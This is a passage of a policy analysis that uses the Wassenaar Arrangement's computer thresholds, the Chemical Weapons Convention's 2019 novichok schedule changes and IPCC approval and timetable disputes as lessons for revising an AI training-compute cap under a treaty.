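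The new formula did not solve this problem. The United States and its partners accepted that they could no longer control the computing power available from ordinary parts, and they concentrated on specialised high-end machines. As a result, the change of formula loosened the limit. Every computer at or below the old threshold of 190,000 MTOPS fell below the new threshold of 0.75 WT, and so did some faster ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected licence applications for high-performance computers to fall by about 90% over six months, or by only six applications. Very few sales had therefore needed a licence even under the old rules.

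A training cap could not drop clusters so easily, because developers train large models on them. But if dangerous training moved to clusters too small for the treaty to monitor, inspectors might eventually have to choose, as the export officials did, between policing ordinary equipment and giving up part of the limit.

APP suited weapons simulations in 2006, but it would be a poor measure for AI. It ignores the short-number operations that inflated CTP, and developers now do most AI training with short numbers. The Nvidia A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers but fewer than 20 trillion with 64-bit numbers, so it scores at most about 6 WT. A future change in how developers train models could make a FLOP count just as misleading. A review body that could change only the numerical limit would then have to ask the treaty's members for a new definition.

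### Why the members kept agreeing

Every revision in the table raised the threshold, in most cases to catch up with computers that manufacturers already sold or would soon sell. Before the 2011 decision, two leading chipmakers had announced processors with eight cores, or computing units, and the members expected manufacturers to adopt them quickly in high-performance computers (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2012). In 2013, the members more than doubled the limit because chips with many cores had kept improving (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2014). The 2015 plenary raised it from 8 to 12.5 WT, and the Bureau put that change into force in September 2016 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2016).

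By 2021, large servers were again close to the limit, which was 29 WT. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), manufacturers expected to pass it with the next generation of processors, and banks, hospitals and genetics researchers wanted faster machines for their databases. A government that refused to raise the threshold would have made exports harder for its own companies as well as everyone else's.

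Consensus also worked because exporters complained more and more as a shared threshold became outdated, until governments acted. An export threshold that stays the same becomes stricter in effect, because more ordinary computers exceed it each year. An extreme example was a separate US limit for states that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. In 2006 that limit was still 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, a processor from 1985, and almost any personal computer exceeded it.

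An unchanged AI cap loosens over time instead, so a company that wanted to train more capable models would have no reason to complain about a deadlock, and its government could obstruct a revision with little harm to its own industry. States that wanted a lower cap would have to persuade the others with evidence of risks, which are harder to demonstrate than lost sales.

Wassenaar's members also had more time to revise their threshold than an AI body would. The threshold rose about 93-fold between the decisions of 2005 and 2021, or by roughly a third per year on average. Under the lowest published estimate for AI, a cap would have to fall by more than a third each year, and under most estimates by two thirds or more. Little changed if delegates missed one of Wassenaar's yearly meetings, but a year's delay in lowering an AI cap could undo most of the previous revision.

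The members deliberately left room for a few years of growth when they chose 70 WT in 2021. An AI review body could do the same by lowering the cap further than it immediately needed to. At a g of 6, a cap meant to last two years without revision would have to start 36 times lower than initially necessary. Governments might accept a limit that was too generous to computer exporters for a couple of years, but they would find it much harder to accept one that blocked harmless AI projects for that long.

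The members, including Russia, have also tightened limits by consensus. In 2011, they added controls on equipment for intercepting mobile phone calls and messages. In 2013, they added very fast oscilloscopes, which engineers use to develop military radars. The 2021 plenary that raised the computer threshold also approved controls on four new technologies, including software for designing advanced chips.

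These controls mostly affected specialised products with few buyers, though. When the members added a type of integrated circuit in 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected no more than 50 extra licence applications a year. A lower training cap would affect the main business of some of the world's most valuable companies.

A tighter control that wins consensus can still fail when governments try to apply it. In 2013, the members agreed to control certain hacking tools and internet surveillance systems, and the United States planned to adopt its version the following September. Security researchers and technology companies then objected that the wording would also cover tools they used to protect computer networks. The members rewrote it in 2017, and the United States did not put its controls into force until 2022. The Experts Group had the technical knowledge to write a control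 but did not anticipate how it would affect people outside government. An AI review body would need a way to hear from developers before a vote without letting them decide the result.

### After Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put this system under much greater strain. Most Wassenaar members imposed sweeping export controls on Russia, but Russia kept its seat and could still block decisions. The other members therefore still needed its consent to add items to lists meant partly to keep sensitive technology away from hostile armed forces.

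The members kept meeting and publishing revised lists, but the changes were mostly small technical ones, and they failed to adopt new controls on several important technologies. Because Wassenaar's discussions are confidential, outsiders cannot see exactly who blocked each proposal, but Western officials have blamed Russia. Like-minded governments later adopted controls on their own for quantum computers, equipment and know-how for making advanced chips, and some machines for 3D-printing metal, which gives a good idea of what had stalled.

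Spain, France, the United Kingdom and Canada were among the countries that introduced national controls on quantum computers in 2023 and 2024. Several of them set the same threshold of 34 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) and the same limits on error rates, which suggests that their governments worked out the text together before adopting it separately. Japan and the Netherlands introduced controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, after talks with the United States.

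In September 2024, the United States adopted its own controls on many of these items. It exempted exports to countries with equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to copy the American list. A year later, the European Commission added many of the same technologies to the EU's common control list. The coalition had achieved much of what a Wassenaar decision would have, without Russia's consent.

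But the coalition's controls took longer to put together. They started on different dates, and for a while companies had to check which products each country covered. Governments with fewer specialists, which usually copy Wassenaar's lists into their own laws, had no agreed text to copy. Wassenaar members outside the coalition had agreed to nothing and could keep selling the same products.

### The cases for and against consensus

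The best argument for consensus is that Wassenaar depends on voluntary compliance. It has no inspectors, court or penalties. Suppose the other members could outvote Germany and restrict exports of a machine tool that German companies sell. Germany could ignore the decision, and its companies might pick up customers from competitors in countries that obeyed. Under consensus, Germany has to agree before the group adopts the control, so it has less reason to ignore it afterwards. A compute treaty with strong inspections and penalties would depend less on voluntary compliance, but it would still need each host government to let inspectors into its data centres.

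Consensus also helps attract and keep members. Russia could join in 1996 knowing that the others could not adopt controls against its wishes. A powerful state considering a compute treaty might demand the same assurance, especially if it feared that rivals would use the cap to slow its companies. Because every member has accepted each change to the lists, none can later complain that the others imposed it.

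The experience since 2022 is the strongest argument against consensus. One member can block a change that nearly all the others support without publishing its reasons, and it keeps its veto even when its own conduct is the reason for a new control. Expelling that member would presumably require consensus too. A compute treaty would face the same danger if a member secretly exceeded the cap and then blocked the revision that would have made its project illegal. Negotiators could limit the damage with a rule that suspends the vote of any member inspectors find in breach, though someone would have to decide when a breach had occurred.

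Consensus among members also gives states outside the group no say. China's clusters were one reason the United States raised the threshold in 2006, but China had no seat in the plenary that agreed to the change. This was tolerable for export controls, because suppliers can restrict their own sales without the customer's approval, but a training cap has to restrain the country that owns the data centre.

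For the same reason, a blocked coalition could not rely on parallel national controls as Wassenaar's members did. The countries that restricted exports of quantum computers and chipmaking equipment after 2022 were mostly the ones that made them. If most parties to a compute treaty lowered their own caps but one large host state refused, developers there could keep training under the old limit. The others could stop supplying it with chips, which would hurt if they controlled most of the supply. But the state would still have the chips already in its data centres, and developers could do more with them as algorithms improved.

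## Changing the lists of controlled chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country that objects to a change in the treaty's lists of chemicals can only send the question to a meeting of all members, where two thirds of those voting can adopt the change. Russia objected to a change in April 2019, then joined a consensus in favour of it that November. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, by contrast, a single member can block a change indefinitely.

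The Convention bans chemical weapons and took effect in April 1997. Its 193 parties all belong to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Every party has a seat in the Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year. The 41-member Executive Council meets more often. Delegates to both follow their governments' instructions. The permanent staff, called the Technical Secretariat, is led by a Director-General and carries out inspections.

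### What the lists do

The treaty has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Governments chose the entries based on toxicity, past use in war and commercial value, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC). Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous chemicals, including the nerve agents sarin and VX, mustard gas and some substances that are one step away from becoming a weapon. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. It must declare the sites that make them and let inspectors in.

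The schedules guide inspections, but the Convention prohibits the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) repeats the treaty's statement that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". An outdated schedule therefore weakens inspections but leaves the ban intact. An outdated compute cap would do more damage, because developers could legally train a dangerous model using compute just below the cap unless the AI treaty also banned such models in general terms.

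### From a proposal to a binding change

*Article XV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains two procedures for changing the treaty. An ordinary amendment first needs a third of the parties to support holding a special conference. A single vote against the amendment there defeats it, and if it passes, every country that voted for it must ratify it. Changes to the schedules of controlled chemicals, and most other technical and administrative changes to the treaty's annexes, follow a quicker procedure in paragraphs 4 and 5.

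Any party can start the quicker procedure by sending a proposal to the Director-General, who forwards it to the others. The Director-General then has 60 days to evaluate the proposal's consequences for the treaty. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Executive Council must recommend that the parties adopt or reject it. That recommendation becomes the decision unless a party objects within another 90 days, in which case the Conference decides at its next session. An approved change takes effect for every party 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, unless the Council recommends a different period or the Conference sets one.

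Lawyers call this tacit acceptance, because silence counts as consent. It means 193 governments don't have to ratify each new entry, and a country with no view on a chemical can do nothing. If nobody objects, a change takes about 360 days: 90 for the Council's review, 90 for objections and 180 more before it takes effect.

One version of the rules in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also treat silence as consent, but it would let the United States or China veto a change. Under the Convention, an objection delays the decision and moves it to a larger body, where the objecting country may still lose.

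An AI treaty could use this procedure by putting its compute threshold in a technical annex, but some governments would probably resist. The quick procedure cannot change the Convention's ban on chemical weapons, which is in the main articles, and the schedules only help to enforce that ban. A compute threshold would be the ban itself, so governments joining the treaty would be agreeing in advance that others could tighten their main obligation without their consent.

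### Votes in the Council and the Conference

The Council needs the votes of two thirds of all its members, or 28 out of 41, to decide a matter of substance, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. But the Council has usually worked by consensus, according to OPCW's *Executive Council*, a public guide to how the Council operates.

Council members serve for two years, and each region of the world has a fixed number of seats. As a rule, sixteen of the 41 seats go to the countries with the most important chemical industries in their regions. Fourteen votes are enough to block a recommendation, so these countries could block one together, but no single country could. A council for AI could similarly reserve seats for the countries that host large data centres, giving them influence without giving any one of them a veto.

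In the Conference, every party has one vote. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII*, the parties first try to reach consensus on substantive matters. If they fail, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and tries to help them agree. After that, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide, and abstentions do not count. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological weapons, notes that the treaty's negotiators included this option because they foresaw that some differences would be impossible to resolve.

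The parties used this voting procedure in November 2019, when they could not agree on a 2020 budget that included money for identifying who had carried out chemical attacks. Russia and China spoke strongly against it. The chair waited the required 24 hours, no country changed its position, and the budget passed by 106 votes to 19, according to CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a set of daily reports for a network of campaign groups. With 125 countries voting, 84 votes would have been enough.

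### Two poisonings and two proposals

On 4 March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. An OPCW team collected its own samples, and several laboratories independently confirmed the chemical that the British had identified. It was a novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War, and was not on any of the convention's schedules. That June the same chemical fatally poisoned Dawn Sturgess in nearby Amesbury.

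Governments soon began discussing a change to Schedule 1, but took months to formally propose one. Kelle, who was a policy officer at the OPCW at the time, traced the dispute in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022). Guatemala raised the idea in the Council on 4 April 2018. Two weeks later, Italy asked the secretariat to work on the problem with scientists and industry, and Russia asked the Director-General to draft a change. But only a party to the treaty can make a formal proposal, and none did until the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted one in October. An AI treaty could avoid such a delay by letting its secretariat or its scientists propose a new cap.

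Russia followed with its own proposal in November. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) reprints the Conference's decisions on both proposals and includes most of the dates in this table.

| Step | US, Canadian and Dutch proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
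| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Executive Council | Recommended, 14 January 2019 | Rejected, 25 February 2019 |
| Objection | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
| Revised version | – | 24 September 2019 |
| Adopted by the Conference | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019 |
| In force | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The joint proposal took almost twenty months to become binding. In that time, at a g of 6, developers under an unchanged AI cap would come to get about twenty times as much from the same compute. Russia's objection accounts for roughly eight of those months. If no party had objected, the proposal would have been approved automatically in April 2019, and the new entries could have taken effect that October. National law can add further delay. The Canada Treaty Series lists the changes as coming into force for Canada in February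 2021, eight months after the OPCW's date for all parties, even though Canada had helped to propose them.

### The fifth group of chemicals

The joint proposal covered two broad families of novichoks. Russia's covered five groups of chemicals. Two overlapped with the joint proposal but were narrower, and the third was a single additional novichok. The fourth was a family of carbamates, which are chemically unrelated to novichoks but act on the body in a similar way. American researchers had studied these carbamates as possible weapons during the Cold War, according to Costanzi Research, the website of the chemist Stefano Costanzi. The secretariat thought these four groups met the treaty's written criteria for Schedule 1 but had doubts about the fifth.

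In January 2019 the Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus. Russia "disassociated" itself, putting its disagreement on record without formally opposing the decision. Opposition would probably have achieved little, since the proposal needed only 28 votes.

Six weeks later, the Council rejected Russia's whole proposal, including the four groups that the secretariat considered suitable. A Canadian diplomat said this was because Russia had refused to remove the fifth group, according to *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019). The Russian embassy in the Netherlands blamed "politicized causes".

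The number of Council members who voted to reject the Russian proposal is uncertain. The Conference later referred to the Council's recommendation on the joint proposal, but OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the decision on the Russian proposal, mentions only the "outcome" of the Council's meeting. Russia's proposal may have fallen short of 28 votes without 28 members voting against it. Article XV has no rule for cases where neither adoption nor rejection gets enough Council votes to be recommended, and an AI treaty with a similar council would need one.

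In April, Russia objected to the joint proposal. *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019) reports that Russia called the text "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view" and one of the chemicals "theoretical". The complaint had some basis, because neither of the two example chemicals in the joint proposal had a number in the standard registry of known chemicals, but the novichoks in Russia's own proposal had no numbers either. On the day Russia objected, Burundi, which had sponsored neither text, objected to the rejection of Russia's proposal. Both proposals therefore went to the Conference, and Russia suggested that the parties consider them as a package.

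Russia and the three sponsors of the joint proposal negotiated over the summer, and the secretariat took part. In September Russia submitted a revised version without the fifth group. When the Conference reached the two proposals on 27 November, no delegation asked to speak, and it adopted both with a single stroke of the gavel.

### Why Russia settled

Russia's motives can only be inferred, but the voting rule gave it good reason to compromise. If the talks had failed, the Conference could have voted on the proposals, and the joint one would probably have won. In June 2018 a majority had given the OPCW the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks, despite opposition from Russia and others. The budget vote the day after the novichok decision split similarly. Russia's own proposal would also have needed a two-thirds majority, and the Council had already rejected it.

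Russia got four groups of chemicals onto the list, including the carbamates from the American programme, by giving up a fifth group. It also avoided a public defeat over a type of poison that many governments accused it of using.

The sponsors also had a reason to make a deal. China, Iran, Russia and Syria had opposed the June 2018 decision, and critics questioned its legitimacy because the parties had voted on it. A vote on Schedule 1 could have drawn the same complaint, and the sponsors could avoid a vote by accepting four groups of chemicals to which the secretariat had no objection. Article XV sends a disputed proposal to the next session of the Conference, so everyone knew in April that the deadline for a deal was November.

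Under Wassenaar's rules, Russia could have kept the fifth group in its proposal and blocked the joint proposal until the others gave in, because it could not have been outvoted and would have faced no deadline to settle.

### Technical judgement or political bargain

The final list includes the four Russian groups that the secretariat found suitable and leaves out the one it doubted. The Conference's decision records that Russia's revised proposal took the secretariat's evaluation into account. Russia accepted this outcome even though it was attacking other work by the OPCW. At the November Conference, it called the organisation's report on a chlorine attack in Syria "a distorted image of reality".

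Experts outside the OPCW had recommended much the same result two months earlier. In an article listed by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Controlling Novichoks after Salisbury* (2019), Costanzi and Gregory Koblentz supported the joint proposal and the uncontroversial parts of Russia's, but urged Russia to withdraw the fifth group. They relied on the secretariat's finding about those chemicals, so their advice was not an independent assessment of them.

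The evaluation also failed to persuade Russia at first. Russia had the secretariat's finding in January 2019 but still insisted on including the fifth group in February. It removed those chemicals only after it had lost in the Council and faced a possible vote in the Conference.

Diplomacy shaped the outcome in other ways. The negotiators could not agree on a single text, so the Conference adopted two overlapping texts, which the secretariat later merged. Adopting both let each side say that the parties had adopted its proposal. The word "novichok" does not appear in the revised schedule. Kelle describes the agreement as a temporary island of cooperation among members who disagreed about almost everything else.

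The parties also left scientific gaps that neither proposal addressed. Costanzi and Koblentz wanted to add another family of novichoks, which Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet weapons chemist, had described. Costanzi also recommended listing the whole family to which Russia's single additional novichok belongs, and examining the ingredients needed to make these agents. A purely scientific review would probably have addressed at least some of these gaps before the list was final.

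The secretariat's evaluation therefore seems to have determined which chemicals could be part of a deal. Without it, the sponsors would have had no neutral grounds for accepting four of Russia's groups and refusing the fifth. The approaching vote gave Russia a reason to make a deal, and technical advice alone might have left the dispute where it was in February 2019.

An evaluation would have less influence over a compute cap than over the lists of chemicals. The secretariat could check each group of chemicals against written criteria and say whether it qualified, but a cap is a number, and diplomats can compromise on a number. If the technical staff recommended 2 × 10^23 FLOP and a government insisted on 8 × 10^23, the members might settle on 4 × 10^23. That cap would be twice as high as the staff advised, and no member would have had to argue that the staff were wrong.

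Most governments also had less at stake in 2019 than they would with AI. Schedule 1 chemicals have few peaceful uses, so a new entry costs industry little. Kelle could not establish how many countries the new entries affected. A country whose companies had to cancel a training run would have far more reason to refuse consent, and might rather be outvoted than be seen to agree.

### The Scientific Advisory Board

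Independent scientists had only a small part in the dispute, although the OPCW has a permanent Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts. Governments nominate candidates, and the Director-General chooses among them after consulting the parties. Members serve in a personal capacity for three-year terms, with at most two terms in a row. They advise the Director-General, who can pass their advice on to governments. The Board has no vote and no formal role in the Article XV procedure.

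In 2011, long before Salisbury, the Board examined claims that the Soviet Union had developed a new generation of nerve agents, the novichoks, while preparing for the treaty's 2013 review conference. Several publications showed possible molecular structures, but they contradicted each other, and many of the structures had no experimental data. Kelle writes that the Board could not confirm any of the claims, and Schedule 1 stayed as it was. Any government that knew more had not made it public.

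Scientists on an AI body could face the same problem if companies or intelligence agencies held the best evidence on g. They would need both independence and a right to see the data.

After the Salisbury attack, the Director-General asked the Board for a report on new nerve agents and asked governments for information. The Board replied on 3 July 2018, again noting the lack of available information. It recommended considering whether Schedule 1 needed new entries, and it wanted the OPCW to give laboratories the data needed to identify the new agents.

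Governments followed both recommendations. The joint proposal arrived in October, and the Council approved laboratory data on new agents for the OPCW's database in 2021 and 2022. The Board may not deserve much credit for the new entries, though, because several governments had been asking for changes since April 2018.

Governments have acted much more slowly on some of the Board's other advice. In 2003 the Board considered chemicals that act on the central nervous system, then often called "non-lethal" weapons, and thought scientists were unlikely to find any that were safe enough. In 2019 Australia, Switzerland and the United States were still preparing a decision against spraying such chemicals in law enforcement. The Conference adopted one in 2021, after a vote.

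The Conference's two decisions on Schedule 1 cite the Director-General's evaluation and don't mention the Board, so the finding that mattered most in the dispute, the doubt about the fifth group, came from permanent staff. Full-time staff can meet a 60-day deadline more easily than a part-time panel. But a government that distrusts the secretariat might find it harder to dismiss the same finding if 25 scientists from different countries had signed it.

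The diplomats needed a lot of scientific help. Kelle recalls their "steep chemistry learning curve" during the negotiations. The Board's chair, Cheng Tang, told the 2019 Conference that diplomacy needed more scientific literacy.

### Poisons outside the list

The 2019 changes are still the only ones the parties have made to Schedule 1. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* lists a budget and Council elections on the agenda for the November 2026 Conference, but no new chemicals.

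The list was out of date again within months. In August 2020, two months after the new entries took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Laboratories found a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but matched none of them. Britain considers it highly likely that another unlisted poison, epibatidine, killed Navalny in 2024, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. The Director-General has confirmed that the Convention covers epibatidine, as the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* noted in March 2026. This required no proposal, evaluation or vote, because the treaty's general ban already applied.

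## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change: scientists write and governments approve

In the novichok dispute, the independent scientists on the OPCW's advisory board had no vote and little influence. Scientists have a much larger role in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They write its reports, and national delegates then approve the summary of each report line by line, by consensus.

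Two United Nations agencies set up the Panel in 1988, and it has 195 member states. Its authors assess other scientists' published research, and governments use these assessments in their negotiations. The Panel does no research of its own and sets no limits on emissions. In a compute treaty, a similar panel could measure algorithmic efficiency and perhaps recommend a cap, but another body would have to adopt it.

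The Panel works in cycles of five to seven years. Each cycle produces three main reports, on the physical science, on the effects of climate change and how to adapt to them, and on ways to cut emissions. A shorter synthesis report follows. The seventh cycle began in July 2023.

### How scientists become authors

Governments and observer organisations, such as scientific societies, nominate authors under procedures that the IPCC adopted in 1999 and has amended several times (IPCC, 2013). The Bureau, a group of experts whom governments elect to lead each cycle, chooses among the nominees. It can also pick people who weren't nominated but whose publications it knows. Each team should cover the range of scientific views, include authors from rich and developing countries, mix newcomers with people who have IPCC experience, and have a balance of men and women. The authors serve as experts in a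 personal capacity, and the Panel doesn't pay them.

For the seventh cycle, the Bureau chose 664 of 3,771 nominees, or about 18% (IPCC, 2025). They come from 111 countries, and 46% are women. Developing countries and those moving from planned to market economies supply 51% of them, up from 44% in the sixth cycle. A few countries still have far more authors than the rest. The climate news site Carbon Brief counted 59 from the United Kingdom and 55 from the United States, together about a sixth of the total (*IPCC's seventh assessment has record high representation from global south*).

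The American number is surprising because the Trump administration had withdrawn from the Panel's work before the Bureau made its selection. American universities and the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, nominated researchers instead. A compute treaty could also let universities and scientific societies nominate experts, so that a government that boycotted the scientific work could not keep its country's experts out.

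Selecting experts would also be harder for AI because many experts on algorithmic efficiency work for AI developers, whereas most climate research comes from universities and public institutes. The Panel has a conflict-of-interest policy, but a compute body would need a stricter one, and the strictest version might exclude most of the people who could do the job.

### From first draft to approved summary

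Governments influence each report before anyone starts writing it, because they agree on its outline, schedule and budget. Some delegates use the outline to steer the content. Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the Panel, complained in 2025 that delegates had questioned, replaced or deleted terms such as "fossil fuels" and "Paris Agreement" in working documents, according to Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025).

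The authors then write a first draft, which other experts normally review for eight weeks. Governments and experts review the second draft for at least eight weeks. Two to four review editors per chapter oversee the process, and the Panel later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' answers. Governments send one more round of written comments on the summary, and then delegates and authors meet to approve it.

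How closely governments examine a text depends on what kind of text it is:

| Text | What governments do | Who controls the content |
|---|---|---|
| Chapters of the main reports | Accept them as a whole | Authors |
| Long version of the synthesis report | Adopt it section by section | Authors and governments |
| Summary for Policymakers | Approve it line by line | Governments, within what the chapters support |
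| Technical Papers on special topics | Comment on drafts | Authors, in consultation with the Bureau |

The summary has to be consistent with the chapters, so the Panel consults the chapters' authors, who can refuse a sentence that their evidence contradicts. But they cannot make governments keep a true sentence, and if delegates fail to agree on a finding, it is usually left out of the summary and appears only in the chapters, which far fewer politicians read.

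The wording that delegates negotiate for the summary can also lead to edits in the scientific chapters. Once governments have accepted the chapters, authors may make substantive changes to them only for consistency with the summary, and must list those changes for the Panel.

### What delegates took out in 2007 and 2014

In April 2007, the Panel met in Brussels to approve a summary on the effects of climate change. The scientists' draft expressed "very high confidence" that regional changes in climate were already affecting many natural systems. On the Panel's scale, that meant at least a nine in ten chance of being correct. China wanted to delete "very", which would have lowered the figure to about eight in ten. According to news reports, the scientists refused and the talks stalled for hours, until the American delegation suggested leaving out the confidence level.

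The approved sentence stated that observations from all continents and most oceans show these effects are happening. The scientists had kept a weaker claim out of the summary, but governments had removed the estimate of certainty. Ordinary readers probably lost little, since the new sentence sounds at least as firm as the old one, but a risk analyst who needed the probability had to look for it elsewhere.

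The argument in Berlin in April 2014 was more serious. The draft summary on cutting emissions had figures that grouped countries by income. They showed rapid growth in emissions from upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China. Several governments objected, partly because the grouping might suggest that these countries should take on new duties in the climate negotiations, and the figures came out. The authors' own Technical Summary, which governments did not approve line by line, kept the breakdown, so readers can compare the two:

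| Authors' Technical Summary | Approved Summary for Policymakers |
|---|---|
| Yearly emissions rose by 10 billion tonnes between 2000 and 2010. Energy supply and industry produced more than 75% of the rise, including 5.9 billion tonnes in upper-middle-income countries. | Yearly emissions rose by 10 billion tonnes between 2000 and 2010. Energy supply produced 47% of the rise, industry 30%, transport 11% and buildings 3%. |

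Participants disagreed publicly about what had happened. In *Science* that July, David Victor and two of his co-authors on the report regretted the loss of information that policymakers needed. Navroz Dubash and two other authors thought the scientists shared the blame. They argued that any way of grouping countries has political implications, which the scientists could have considered more carefully when they chose how to present the data.

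Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, gave a harsher account of the same meeting in an open letter. He wrote that delegates had removed almost 75% of the summary's text on his subject because they would approve only wording that no government found uncomfortable.

These cases are memorable because they went badly, so they are a poor guide to what approval usually does. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach et al., 2016) is more systematic. It compares drafts of several summaries with the approved versions and follows one summary through every stage of revision. Government review and approval generally made the summaries longer, by 17% to 53%, but politically sensitive passages shrank when delegates could not reach consensus on them. In the summary followed throughout, authors made most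 of the changes before the approval session, in response to written comments. Delegates at the session mostly asked for policy relevance, more examples and finer distinctions in expert judgement.

Christopher Field, who co-wrote the study, had helped lead the Panel's work on climate impacts, so he was not a neutral observer. Length is also a crude measure, since a summary can grow while its main finding gets weaker. Still, the study suggests that delegates leave most of the science alone and mainly cut passages that affect national interests. This is a problem for a compute body, because its central finding would affect national interests every time.

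### Why governments approve the text at all

The Panel regards approval as a strength. It has listed word-by-word approval as one of the four main components of its assessments, alongside balanced author teams, full coverage of the literature and two stages of review, according to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. A government that has agreed to every sentence can hardly dismiss the findings later as the opinion of foreign academics. *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*, a December 2026 report by the German news agency dpa, describes approved findings as a factual basis that all governments recognise. The Panel's reports helped persuade governments to include the 1.5-degree goal in the 2015 Paris Agreement, and international courts have cited them.

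But a government can leave the Panel even after approving its work. The United States, previously the Panel's largest funder, approved the summaries of the sixth assessment cycle, which ended in 2023. Its delegates stayed away from the Panel's meeting in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025, and the country quit the Panel in January 2026, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), a Reuters investigation. One administration's approval did little to bind the next, so a compute treaty could not rely on such approval to keep a powerful member from leaving.

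Critics complain that approval dilutes findings and takes too long. Mach's study shows mixed evidence of dilution. Approval sessions are fairly short. The rules allow five to seven working days for the synthesis report. Since 2024, though, governments have caused a much longer delay by failing to agree on when the authors should finish.

### Three years of argument over a date

Governments used to settle the timetable in "a matter of minutes", according to Robert Vautard, one of the scientists leading the seventh cycle. They routinely followed the scientists' recommendation (Øvrebø, 2026, *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp*). For this cycle, they have failed to agree at repeated sessions, starting in Istanbul in January 2024.

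The date matters because the "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement, ends at a UN summit in late 2028. The scientists in charge proposed to finish all three main reports by September 2028. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus wanted to wait until 2029 for the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026). Kenya and China have also asked for more time. European, Latin American and small island states want the reports before the summit, as does the negotiating group of the least developed countries.

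Supporters of the earlier dates suspect that oil producers want to avoid pressure to cut emissions. Russia calls that a "deliberate misrepresentation" and argues that tying the reports to UN negotiations would damage the Panel's independence. Vautard replies that he and his colleagues based their dates on the expected workload rather than on the summit.

The argument for more time has some merit. Researchers in poorer countries struggle to publish in time for the authors to include their work, and some cannot easily leave their jobs for unpaid writing. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, said that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". The Bureau chose the authors only in August 2025, which leaves them less than three years to finish the first report. But the least developed countries, which have the fewest resources, still prefer the faster schedule.

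The October 2026 session in Addis Ababa at least narrowed the choices. Jim Skea, the Panel's chair, created a small negotiating group on the second day, and by the end of the week it had reduced seven proposals to four (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
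| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The slowest option would deliver the final report at most ten months later than the fastest, but after almost three years of arguing, governments still could not choose. Skea suspended the session without a timetable or a budget and called the result a "profound disappointment", as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported. The members met again online in early December and agreed on a budget for 2027, which averted the immediate financial crisis. They postponed the decision on the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027.

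### How a minority could hold up the schedule

Portfolio reported that most governments at the Hangzhou session had supported a plan to finish by August 2028, so a majority vote might have ended the dispute in early 2025. The Panel's rules may allow such a vote. Its general principles call for members to seek consensus, but let them settle procedural questions under the regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, which provide for votes, and a publication date looks like a procedural question. Members have still kept seeking consensus, perhaps because governments that lost a vote on the date might refuse to endorse the reports.

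Consensus would have done less harm with a different default outcome. When members could not agree in Lima in October 2025, they passed a temporary measure that let the authors continue in 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, whose reporters attend the closed meetings. This made postponement easy, and every delay helped governments that wanted later dates by making the earlier dates harder to meet. Skea had warned that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if members set the schedule by the end of 2026. They missed that deadline, so supporters of a later date may get their way without the Panel agreeing to it.

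If members of a compute treaty could postpone a decision while the old cap stayed in force, states that opposed a lower cap would have the same advantage. The timetable dispute also shows that a scientific body can lose time over matters that seem administrative. Founding governments could write each review date into the treaty and fund the scientists for several years at once, so that nobody had to approve either again.

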